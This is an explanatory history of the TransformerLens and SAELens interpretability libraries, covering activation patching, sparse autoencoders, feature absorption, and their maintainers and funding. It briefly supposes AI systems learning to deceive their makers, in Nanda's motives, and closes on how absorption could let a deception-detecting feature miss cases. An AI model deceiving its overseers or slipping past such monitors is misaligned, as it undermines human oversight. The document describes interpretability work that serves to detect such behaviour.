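# The maintainers of TransformerLens and SAELens

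## What the libraries do and how Neel Nanda began TransformerLens

TransformerLens and SAELens are free Python libraries for studying what happens inside language models while they process text. Neel Nanda began TransformerLens in 2022, under the name EasyTransformer, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it today. Joseph Bloom started SAELens, which David Chanin and others now help to maintain. Both libraries are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms a trained neural network has learned. These algorithms have no readable source code because they result from training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the network predicts text well. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Nanda likened the work to recovering the source code of a compiled program.

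### Activations and hooks

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual teaching example. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. Heads and MLPs read from one running vector per token, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

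Every vector that the model computes along the way is an activation. Someone who only uses the model can ignore the activations, but interpretability researchers study them. In his tutorial for the library, the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda loads GPT-2 Small with one line of code and runs a 33-token sentence through it with a function named `run_with_cache`, which returns the logits and the activations. The activations include the first layer's attention patterns, which are twelve 33-by-33 grids, one per head. The entries in each grid give the weight that the head puts on each earlier token.

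To change an activation, the researcher writes a hook, a function attached to a named point inside the model. When the computation reaches that point, the library passes the current activation to the hook, and the model continues with whatever the hook returns. Nanda's first example sets the output of one attention head in the first layer to zero and runs the model on the same sentence again. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises from 3.999 to 4.117, so the head contributed slightly to the model's predictions.

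A hook can also read activations without changing them. Nanda uses one to search for induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". He feeds the model 50 random tokens, then the same 50 again, and measures how strongly each head attends from a repeated token to the one 49 places back, which followed that token's first occurrence. Head 5 in layer 5 scores very high. The search takes a few lines of code, and the library's main benefit is making such experiments short to write.

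SAELens adds tools for training and using sparse autoencoders, small networks that express activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The maintainers of each library review contributed code, fix bugs, publish releases and decide what to support next.

### Patching one sentence

Setting a head to zero shows that the head matters, but not what it matters for. Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes.

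The standard test case is indirect object identification. When a sentence opens with John and Mary going to the store and continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", a reader expects "John" next. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Since a model turns logits into probabilities by taking exponentials, a logit difference of *d* means that the correct name is e^*d* times as probable as the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

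Nanda's tutorial uses the sentence above as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which changes the correct answer from "John" to "Mary". For each run, he measures the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". The clean run gives 4.276, which makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary". The corrupted run gives −2.738, which makes "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John".

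Then comes the patch. Nanda runs the corrupted prompt once more, with a hook that overwrites the residual stream at one layer and one token with the value stored from the clean run. To express how far this moves the model back towards its clean answer, he rescales the result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose that the patched run gives a logit difference of 2.5. That number is illustrative; the other two are the measured ones.

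score = (2.5 − (−2.738)) / (4.276 − (−2.738)) = 5.238 / 7.014 ≈ 0.75

The patch would have closed about three quarters of the gap. A patch scores 0 if it changes nothing and 1 if it closes the gap completely. The score can exceed 1 if the patch pushes the model past its clean answer, or drop below 0 if it pushes the model further toward the wrong one.

Nanda repeats the patched run for every layer and every token, which comes to about two hundred runs for this one sentence. Some of the scores are known in advance. Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two runs are identical before the changed word, and patching any token there scores exactly 0. Patching the changed word itself before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run and scores exactly 1. The researcher learns from the other scores that the information stays at the changed word through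 the early layers, until a few heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token, where the model uses it to predict the name. The researcher can then study those heads instead of the whole network.

The results of activation patching are easy to over-interpret, and Nanda later co-wrote a guide to the pitfalls, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that a patch only traces the difference between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds the components that handle the person. It misses any component that only registers that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for a country.

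A patch can also score zero when the model does need the patched activation. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, therefore goes too far in teaching that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case in which component C responds only when A and B are both right. Copying a clean A into the corrupted run then changes nothing, because B is still wrong. Copying a corrupted A into the clean run would show that the model needs it. But this reverse experiment fails where either A or B is enough, because the unpatched one is still right. Patching clean into corrupted, as in Nanda's tutorial, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

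The choice of metric also affects the results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared metrics on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger GPT-2 model. The last token of a sentence's subject looked more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

### From Garcon to EasyTransformer

Nanda learned to work this way at Anthropic, on the interpretability team that Chris Olah led. He had finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent a year on internships at AI safety groups. He told the video podcast The Inside View in 2023 that none of the internships had really clicked.

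The team's main tool was Garcon, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described in *Garcon* in December 2021. A researcher starts a server that holds the model, connects to it from a notebook, and attaches a function to one of the model's named "probe points". The function receives the activation at that point and may return a replacement. Garcon was around 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems, and the company came to use it for essentially all of its interpretability work. Outsiders could not run it because, as Elhage and colleagues wrote, the implementation was closely tied to Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure.

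When Nanda left Anthropic to do research on his own, he lost access to Garcon. In his creator's note in the TransformerLens README, the introductory page of its code repository, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He writes that there was excellent free software for using and training models, such as that from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library is the usual source of open models, but very little for studying their inner workings. So he wrote EasyTransformer. He says Garcon inspired its core features, and he credits Nelson Elhage and Olah with building Garcon.

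TransformerLens hooks do the same job as Garcon probes, but the two tools were built under opposite constraints. Anthropic needed Garcon for models too large for one machine, and Elhage and colleagues decided against saving every activation by default because that would have produced an enormous amount of data. Nanda was writing for people using small models in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser. With a small model, a researcher can save every activation first and decide afterwards which ones to look at.

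In the description of TransformerLens 1.0.0, Nanda gave his design principle as keeping the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result as short as possible, so that research could "feel like play". To that end, he wrote a single implementation of the transformer, later named HookedTransformer, and loaded the weights of many different models into it, rather than adapting his tools to each model's existing code. An experiment written for one model could then run on another after changing the model's name in one line. He acknowledged in the same description that this made the code hard to read, because one implementation had to cover many slightly different designs. It also limited the library to models that somebody was willing to translate. His tutorial put the number at more than 40. The current README lists over 9,000, most of them supported only because TransformerBridge, a newer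 class, wraps the models' original code instead.

### The fork behind *Interpretability in the Wild*

Wang and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the first large demonstration of the library in November 2022, when they published their account of indirect object identification. They traced the behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

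Wang and colleagues also found that when they disabled the name movers, other heads that had been idle took over the job. Such backups make an important head look dispensable, and patching alone can hide them. The circuit passed several of their tests but failed the hardest ones, so the explanation is good but incomplete. Nanda still thought highly of it. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* he called it perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model, and he told AXRP that he wanted at least twenty.

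For their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a fork of EasyTransformer, a separate copy of the code that they could change without asking Nanda. In the README for *Easy-Transformer*, Redwood Research calls the copy a "one-time code drop" and directs anyone who wants to build on the work to TransformerLens, where a demo repeats a number of the experiments. This is a sensible division of labour, since a paper's code has to reproduce the paper, while a library has to be maintained so that it keeps working for people whose experiments its author has never heard of.

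The paper's link still uses the old name. Nanda renamed the library TransformerLens at about this time, and he was using the new name by the AXRP interview, published in February 2023. Some older code no longer ran after the change, even with the import line updated. Nanda kept the earlier version available for anyone who needed it.

### Nanda's motives and his move to DeepMind

On the AXRP podcast, Nanda described the library as infrastructure "designed to make research fun and not a massive headache". Fun was also the first reason he gave for working in the field. The second was the risk from AI systems, which he expected to reach or exceed human-level intelligence. He thought it might be hard to tell from their behaviour whether they shared their makers' aims or had learned to deceive, so he wanted researchers to be able to check by looking inside them.

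Nanda also wanted to draw more people into the field, according to his creator's note. He argued that many open problems needed only a small model, so good free tools would let people contribute without a job at a large laboratory.

He also worried that understanding networks better could help companies build more powerful ones, and he told AXRP that this was "by far" his strongest guess at how his work might do harm. He was less worried about work on small models and general techniques, which roughly describes TransformerLens. His hopes for the field have since narrowed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained that his team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to work that it could test against concrete safety goals.

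That team is at Google DeepMind, and joining it ended Nanda's time as an independent researcher. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said in his introduction that Nanda was independent when they recorded the episode and would join DeepMind around its release. That puts the move in early 2023, within months of the *Interpretability in the Wild* paper. Nanda expected to work there as an individual researcher, but he later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with its own podcast, that the team's lead stepped down a few months after he arrived and he ended up running the team.

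## Who has maintained TransformerLens since Nanda, and who paid

The upkeep of TransformerLens passed from Nanda to Joseph Bloom, then to Bryce Meyer and then to Jonah Larson.

### Bloom and the backlog

Bloom came to AI safety from computational biology, after two years as a data scientist at a startup that studied proteins. In one of his early projects, he used TransformerLens to look at the activations of decision transformers, which learn to choose actions rather than words. The TransformerLens README still links to his code as an example.

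In a 2023 profile on Manifund, a website where people raise money for projects, Bloom called himself "one of two current maintainers of TransformerLens". He did not say who the other was or when he had started. He described himself as independently funded, but his grants were for research. For instance, in *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain a grant to him for work on decision transformers without mentioning the library. He apparently maintained TransformerLens in the time left over from his research.

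Around the start of 2024, Bloom told his donors that he had switched to sparse autoencoders and had written his own code for training them. Meanwhile, TransformerLens was accumulating pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only after a maintainer reviews and merges them. Many had been waiting a long time when Meyer arrived.

### Meyer's first month

Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0*, his announcement of that release, that Bloom asked him in a chat at the end of March 2024 whether he might like to become the primary maintainer. He started part-time at the beginning of April. He had just under 15 years' experience as a software engineer, ranging from embedded computing to API design, and had been seriously involved in AI safety for about nine months.

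In his first month he dealt with every open pull request. He merged around 30, from about 20 people, which suggests that the library had been short of reviewers rather than contributors. The changes added support for newer models, including Mixtral and LLaMA 3. He planned to turn next to the issue tracker, which was still full of bug reports and feature requests.

Meyer wrote that he was "not a researcher" and that this gave him an outsider's perspective. He tried to make up for it by speaking to around a dozen users about what they needed and inviting anyone else, from beginners to experts, to book a call. One of the most common complaints was that the library did not support the model a user wanted to study.

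Many of his first changes were invisible to those users. One file had grown to nearly 3,000 lines and held 18 classes, so he gave each class its own file without changing how anyone's code used them. He also split the tests into unit tests, which check a function in isolation, and integration tests, which check that parts work together. If every unit test passes and an integration test fails, a programmer can rule out much of the code before looking for the bug.

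He also moved day-to-day development to a separate branch, a parallel copy of the code. Before that, every accepted change went straight into the main branch, which was also the source for the documentation on the project's website. Users who had installed the latest release could therefore read about functions their copy did not contain.

### Why the next release was 2.0

The 2.0 release changed little for most users. Meyer chose the number because he wanted the project to follow semantic versioning, a convention in which the version number shows whether an upgrade can break existing code. In a version such as 2.3.1, the last number goes up when the maintainers fix a bug without changing how people use the library, and the middle number goes up when they add a feature. The first number has to go up when they remove anything that users' code might depend on.

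TransformerLens had not kept to this in its 1.x releases. While updating old demonstration notebooks, Meyer found several cases in which a later version had renamed something that users' code could refer to. If a researcher's script looked up a stored activation by name, for example, even a minor update, say from 1.4 to 1.5, would break the script if it changed that name. Meyer concluded that anyone moving a project from version 1.0 to 1.17 might have to change their code.

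He thought listing all the breakages would be a poor use of time. Instead, he started afresh at 2.0 and promised that code written for it would run on every later 2.x release. If a maintainer renamed something, the old name would keep working as an alias for the new one until the next major version. Two features already marked for removal would stay until 3.0.

Meyer removed HookedSAETransformer from 2.0 at the last minute and directed its users to Bloom's SAELens. Contributors had just added the class, which inserts sparse autoencoders into a model. Under the new rules, a major release was the right time to remove it. The removal also settled that TransformerLens would handle models and SAELens would handle autoencoders.

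The promise helps researchers who return to an experiment after a year, but the maintainer has to test and document every old name that still works.

Meyer was less sure how to solve the shortage of supported models. His plans for the following year listed three ideas: a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plugins that outsiders could publish, and a more modular way of configuring models inside the library. He thought it very likely that none of them would solve the problem. The wrapper was close to what became TransformerBridge, the main feature of the 3.0 release.

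### The Long-Term Future Fund

When Meyer announced 2.0, he was still part-time and hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year. According to one secondary list of grants, he received a $90,000 stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund in April 2024, the month he started. That would fit his plans, but the fund's own report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), ends just before that month, so it can't be used to confirm the figure.

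The fund pooled donations and made mostly small grants, which in its later years went chiefly to work on risks from AI. It often paid individuals to work on a project for a fixed period. Bergal and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb of offering new grantees roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry. The grants did not include health insurance or an office, and were often less secure than a job. For an engineer with 15 years of experience, maintaining a free library on these terms would normally mean a pay cut.

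Money at the fund was tight in the period before Meyer started. The managers raised their general bar for grants at the end of 2022, when less money became available for projects of this kind. They estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar. They raised it again during 2023 because the fund itself was running short of money, and the bar peaked around September. By the time of the next report, new donations had let them lower it to about its early 2023 level. They accepted 37.4% of applications in the sixteen months to April 2023 and 19.3% in the eleven months after that.

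The managers also became stricter about mechanistic interpretability in particular. Zhang and colleagues explain that the field had made advances, some by the fund's own grantees, and that other organisations were now funding and hiring in it. The managers wanted to encourage other kinds of technical safety work. They called the change "mild/moderate" and said they remained broadly optimistic about interpretability. If the date of Meyer's stipend is right, he received it after this change, so the stricter bar did not rule out funding for work on the field's tools.

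Shared tools are hard for a fund to judge, as another grant in the same report illustrates. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that builds and maintains websites for people in AI safety, received $99,330, mostly to pay staff for a year. One fund manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who examined it closely thought it fell short of the fund's bar, and it passed only after a vote. Oliver Habryka, who favoured it, was not particularly enthusiastic about any single website, but he had heard of many people whom the group had helped in small ways. He argued that good infrastructure work often consists of "illegible and diffuse support". Someone who reviews other people's pull requests has the same difficulty showing a funder what the money bought.

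### Bridge funding from Manifund

By the summer of 2025, Meyer had a working prototype of TransformerBridge and was looking for money again, this time to finish it. On Manifund, he asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work, in which he planned to bring the new code to beta, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal was $30,000, which would have allowed Meyer to manage TransformerLens for the rest of 2025.

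Most of the money that followed came through regranting. As Manifund explains it, a donor gives a budget to an individual, called a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. A regrantor who knows a field can back a small project quickly because no committee has to agree first. Nanda was among the first ten regrantors for 2025. Manifund gave each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000 that year and expected grants of roughly $5,000 to $50,000.

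Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, gave $13,000, exactly the cost of the first two months. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public index of these grants, Ryan Kidd added about $3,000 in July and Austin Chen about $2,000 in August. Regrantors gave about $18,000 in total, well short of the $30,000 goal. The project may have raised more, since ordinary donors can also give through the site.

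These were small sums even for Manifund, whose regrantors gave out about $2 million in that year's round. TransformerLens received less than 1% of it. The public list of Nanda's donations includes $60,000 for a fellowship for people who blog about AI and, some months later, $200,000 for Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle very capable AI. The TransformerLens grant was probably small because Meyer asked for little. Nanda covered the full immediate request.

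In his comment on the appeal, Nanda also declared a conflict of interest, because he had created the library, though he had not been involved for a while, and several of his own projects would benefit from the new code. He said he would gain nothing financially. The conflict was real but hard to avoid, because the people best able to judge whether TransformerBridge was worth building were TransformerLens users. Callum McDougall, who wrote a widely used course on the library, also supported the appeal and called keeping such libraries running smoothly "a neglected and difficult task".

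The grant led to a beta, which Meyer said he had released in a later, undated update on the same page. He planned to publish a second the next day. The beta covered about 90% of what people did with the old version, and he had decided not to make the release official until it covered everything. When asked what else he needed, he replied that full-time development now had funding "through the end of the year", presumably 2025, but he did not say who was providing it.

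### Larson and release 3.0

Jonah Larson, a software engineer with a decade of experience who had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in a previous job, handled the official release. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) writes that Meyer introduced him to the library. He followed the work on 3.0 from the summer of 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026 because Meyer needed "to take a step back". Larson doesn't say why, and neither man connects it to money in his account. Larson also doesn't mention a salary or grant of his own.

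This handover was smoother than the previous one. Larson had already worked on the code for some months, and Meyer kept helping him while he finished the release. Larson credits Meyer with the design and says the release is largely due to him. Bloom found Meyer through a conversation, and Meyer found Larson among his former colleagues, both without an open search. This brought the library two experienced engineers, but the succession depended on whom the outgoing maintainer knew.

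Larson released TransformerLens 3.0 on 17 April 2026, about two months after taking over. It supported 48 model architectures, while 2.0 had supported roughly two dozen families. It also included tests for each new adapter, the piece of code that connects an architecture to the library, to check that a model gives the same outputs in TransformerLens as in Hugging Face's code. Meyer had planned in 2024 to have contributors show this for newly added models, and had proposed a small tool to make the comparison.

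Larson also followed Meyer's versioning rules. The two features that Meyer had marked for removal in 3.0 were gone. Many hooks had new names. For example, the hook where the residual stream enters the first layer changed from `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old names still worked, so researchers did not have to rewrite their notebooks at once. Larson expects to keep the old names throughout 3.x and may drop them in 4.0, since each one adds to the upkeep. He also intends to remove HookedTransformer, Nanda's original model class, in the next major version, though he says the decision is not yet official.

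Larson planned to spend the weeks after the release fixing bugs, working through the remaining pull requests and opening a permanent user survey. He was also building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters for new architectures. He hoped eventually to fully automate writing adapters, which was part of the work that had caused the backlog of model requests.

Meyer stayed with the project. After the 3.0 release, the top of the TransformerLens README named him and Larson as maintainers, while the credits further down still named only Meyer. The README asks researchers to use a citation that lists Nanda and Bloom, so a paper that follows it doesn't credit Meyer or Larson, who built the current version.

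### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

Later in 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed after its managers decided to step back. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. One of the managers explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many other organisations now made grants in AI safety, and that the managers had other projects they thought more valuable. Some of the grants he had most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were also legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The managers closed the fund instead of handing over its name because they thought its reputation rested on their own judgement and a new team should earn its own reputation.

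About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside three quarters of it for existing applicants and similar projects, to distribute mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together. The rest went to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has its own full-time staff. EA Funds says anyone, including individuals, can apply at any time, and that grants will typically be below $150,000. Meyer's request to Manifund was well below that amount.

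However, the new fund is looking for early-stage work. On the fund's page, EA Funds invites applications from individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with new projects. A maintainer who wanted to rebuild part of a library, much as Meyer did with TransformerBridge, could apply on those terms. A year of reviewing pull requests for a library that dates from 2022 would be harder to describe as new.

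## SAELens: its maintainers, its money and its method

Joseph Bloom wrote the first version of SAELens with money he raised for a different project. He switched projects because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed a promising way to turn a model's activations into something a person could read.

### Splitting an activation into features

In GPT-2 Small, each residual-stream activation is a list of 768 numbers, and a single one of them rarely means anything on its own. The model seems to represent a concept as a direction, which is a particular mixture of the 768 numbers. It can hold far more than 768 concepts because their directions may overlap slightly. An SAE tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. It has an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is present:

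f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation and f is a list of strengths, one per feature. The encoder subtracts a learned offset, b_dec, and compares what is left with each row of the matrix W_enc, which has one row per feature. It then adds a learned number from b_enc, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature that falls short of its threshold does not fire. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

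x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies the directions by their strengths, adds them up and puts the offset back. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. This second term penalizes every feature that fires, so the SAE learns to use few of them.

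Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, x = (4, 5), and that the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b_dec be (1, 1), which leaves (3, 4). If the encoder's rows equal the directions, the three comparisons give 3, 4 and 5. With b_enc = (−5, −5, −0.5), these become −2, −1 and 4.5, so only the third feature fires:

f = (0, 0, 4.5)

x̂ = 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (3.7, 4.6)

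loss = (0.3² + 0.4²) + 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.25 + 0.90 = 1.15, taking λ = 0.2

The first two features could have rebuilt x perfectly with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty alone would then have been 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, which is more than the single feature's total loss, including its small error.

### From training text to a spliced model

To train an SAE, SAELens first runs a language model over a large body of text and collects the activations at one hook point. The example in SAELens' *Training SAEs* processes 16 stretches of 256 tokens at a time and holds 64 batches in a buffer. Bloom's early code kept activations from about 500,000 tokens, and refilled and shuffled the store whenever training had used half of it. Without shuffling, the SAE would train on long runs of similar activations from the same text.

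To train an SAE, the researcher chooses the hook point, the number of features and λ, and the library handles the rest. The developers write in the migration guide for version 6 of SAELens that they expect most users to load SAEs that somebody else has trained. Loading one takes a single call, and the example in Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation uses an SAE from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models.

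The last step is to splice the SAE into the model. The model computes as usual up to the chosen point, the SAE encodes and decodes the activation x, and the model continues from the result, x̂, instead of x. Between encoding and decoding, a researcher can set one feature to zero and see how the output changes, as Nanda did with a whole attention head. The HookedSAETransformer class, which Meyer had removed from TransformerLens, does the splicing. It is still the closest link between the two libraries, though SAELens also works without TransformerLens.

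### Bloom's grants and his change of plan

Bloom's first grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave him $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research on circuits in decision transformers, according to Bergal and colleagues. The grant was unrelated to SAEs. That summer he raised additional money on Manifund and eventually withdrew $51,400, made up of two $25,000 donations and $1,400 in small sums.

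Accounts of who gave the two large donations differ. Looking back in 2026, Manifund credits Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch with $25,000 for Bloom and $2,500 for a website called Neuronpedia, but these were two separate grants. Abramovitch gave the $25,000 to Bloom from his regranting budget, and Chen gave the $2,500 to Neuronpedia. Dylan Mavrides gave Bloom the other $25,000 from his own money, so it doesn't belong in a list of regrants. Bloom also named Mavrides and Abramovitch as his two significant funders.

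Bloom's research went more slowly than he had hoped. In a progress update on Manifund, he described two results from the previous four months. He and Jay Bailey had found and altered the representation of a goal in a small model that moves around a grid. With Matthew Watkins, he had shown that a language model's token vectors contain spelling information that researchers could edit. Bloom thought some of this work might already be redundant and did not feel he could claim to have "moved the needle" on alignment or interpretability.

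SAEs, by contrast, excited him, and he compared them to DNA sequencing. He asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch, also consulted Nanda, and switched once they agreed. By then he also had a grant from Lightspeed Grants that would cover another six months. He joined MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, to work under Nanda, and turned down its funding because he had enough. He built his training code on several open-source libraries.

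He was more worried about the cost of compute. Training one SAE on GPT-2 Small could take 12 hours at $3 an hour, so a set of 12, one for each layer, would cost about $400. He called this a lower bound, since nobody gets the settings right the first time, and thought his earlier budget of $10,000 a year might need to be two to five times larger.

### Twelve autoencoders and a bug

Bloom released the set, with the training code, in February 2024. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he reports that the time needed to train an SAE had fallen from more than 12 hours to about three. At three hours each and his earlier hourly price, the whole set would have cost about $108 to train.

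Bloom trained each SAE on 300 million tokens of web text. Each had 24,576 features, 32 for every number in the activation, and on average between 12 and 71 of them fired per token, depending on the layer. To check how much information the SAEs lost, Bloom spliced them into the model one at a time. This raised GPT-2's loss on ordinary text from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57. The SAEs for the early layers raised it least, but in some of them about a fifth of the features were dead, meaning they never fired.

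SAE training often produces dead features, which never fire. They get no signal for how to improve, so they stay dead and waste computing power. Bloom credited much of his speed-up to ghost gradients, a remedy from Anthropic that adds a term to the loss to push dead features towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct. Within a day of publication, a reader found that he had implemented it wrongly. His code applied an exponential function to each feature's value after ReLU instead of before it. ReLU always gives zero for a dead feature, so the exponential gave the same result whether the feature was close to firing or far from it.

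Bloom reran the experiments and corrected the post. The SAEs were still good, but largely because he had also cut the number of features, and smaller SAEs have fewer dead features. This is a reason to publish training code with the results, since a reader with only the SAEs could hardly have found the mistake.

### Chanin, Tigges, Duong and Decode Research

David Chanin was the next maintainer. PyPI's *SAE Lens* page for version 3.9.2 lists him and Bloom, and the README later added Curt Tigges and Anthony Duong. The project had 58 contributors in December 2025. In *SAELens*, Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to cite all four maintainers, which gives the newer ones academic credit that newer TransformerLens maintainers do not get.

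SAELens also gained an organisation when Bloom co-founded Decode Research with Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. The site began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, then became a game in which players wrote explanations of what a neuron responds to. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored better than GPT-4's. In early 2024, at Bloom's urging, Lin closed the game and rebuilt the site for researchers. Visitors can now look up a feature and see the texts on which it activates most strongly. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page still offers Bloom's original twelve SAEs alongside later ones from OpenAI and Apollo Research.

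Decode attracted more money than either library had alone. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who wrote *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, put total funding for Bloom's associated projects at over $500,000 in a funding request from about 2024, mostly through Decode and Neuronpedia. It is unclear how much of this paid for work on SAELens.

Bloom and Tigges, two of the people who knew the research best, then moved on. Bloom went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, where he now leads the work on model transparency. Tigges left Decode in 2025. Nanda was sorry to see him go, because Tigges had been the main person there with a research background. Nanda asked Chanin to apply for a grant, and in August 2025 he funded the full request, $6,800 for SAELens and Decode's other projects. In his comment on Manifund, Nanda praised Lin's engineering and said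 Chanin's research experience would complement it, singling out Chanin's paper on feature absorption.

Nanda had given much more to research on SAEs than to this library. His earlier donations on Manifund include $55,000 for a project to improve SAEs and $11,000 for another to understand their features. $6,800 would not pay an engineer for long, though the difference may only reflect what people asked for, as with Meyer's appeal.

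The code was the last part of SAELens to move. It was previously hosted under Bloom's personal account on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. On 27 October 2025, according to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), the developers changed the addresses in the documentation to those of Decode's repository. The move helps continuity because an organisation can give a new maintainer control without depending on one person's account.

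### Version 6

By the time of these changes, the developers had rewritten much of the library. They published a first trial version of SAELens 6 in April 2025 and the finished one on 14 July, according to piwheels' *sae-lens* page. Researchers had invented several new kinds of SAE since Bloom's release. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature a threshold it must exceed. The old code had put the settings for every kind in one long list, though many of them made no sense together. Version 6 gave each kind its own class and separated the training code from the language model, so that people could train SAEs on vision models too.

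The developers also deleted options that had gone out of use, including ghost gradients and the special starting value for b_dec. Bloom had listed that starting value among his three most useful tricks 17 months earlier. Another change fixed the penalty. If the penalty counts only the strengths in f, an SAE can lower it without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. SAELens now always multiplies each strength by the length of its direction first. This makes no difference in the example above, where every direction has length 1.

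Some of these changes broke existing training code, and the developers apologised for that in the guide. The old way of loading an SAE still worked but produced a warning.

New releases followed quickly, including ten between 13 and 28 October 2025. Chanin, Lin and Duong appear in that month's release notes. One contributor described the first draft of a new SAE type as "clauded", presumably meaning that Claude wrote it. The contributors then fixed a series of errors and compared the result with the original implementation.

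Since then Chanin has done most of the visible work. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) named him as the library's active developer. He added a benchmark in April and support for more SAEs in May. By October, Neuronpedia listed SAEs he had trained on the recent open models Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Lin still runs the website. Bloom's latest visible contribution is a suggestion for a Neuronpedia feature, acknowledged with thanks in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

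### Features that fail to fire

Bloom once compared SAEs to a microscope that researchers were still perfecting. He wrote beneath the request by Clarke and colleagues that researchers could not yet tell which parts of the image were "scratches on the lens". The maintainers themselves found one of the worst of these flaws.

Chanin, Bloom and four co-authors describe feature absorption in *A Is for Absorption*, which ML Anthology lists among the NeurIPS papers of 2025. They tested SAEs on identifying the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. An SAE often has a feature that seems to fire on every word starting with S. In an example of absorption from one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, that feature did not fire on the word "short", and a separate feature for "short" fired in its place. They found absorption across hundreds of SAEs, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not get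 rid of it.

The loss function causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that the activation for "short" is their sum. An SAE that represents both with separate features fires each at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. It could instead tilt its "short" feature to point halfway between the two directions. That feature alone, firing at √2 ≈ 1.41, reconstructs the activation just as well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Because "short" always starts with S, the tilt causes no errors elsewhere. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short".

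These gaps are a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model. A deception feature might look reliable on every example a researcher checks and still miss a common kind of deception because a narrower feature has absorbed it.

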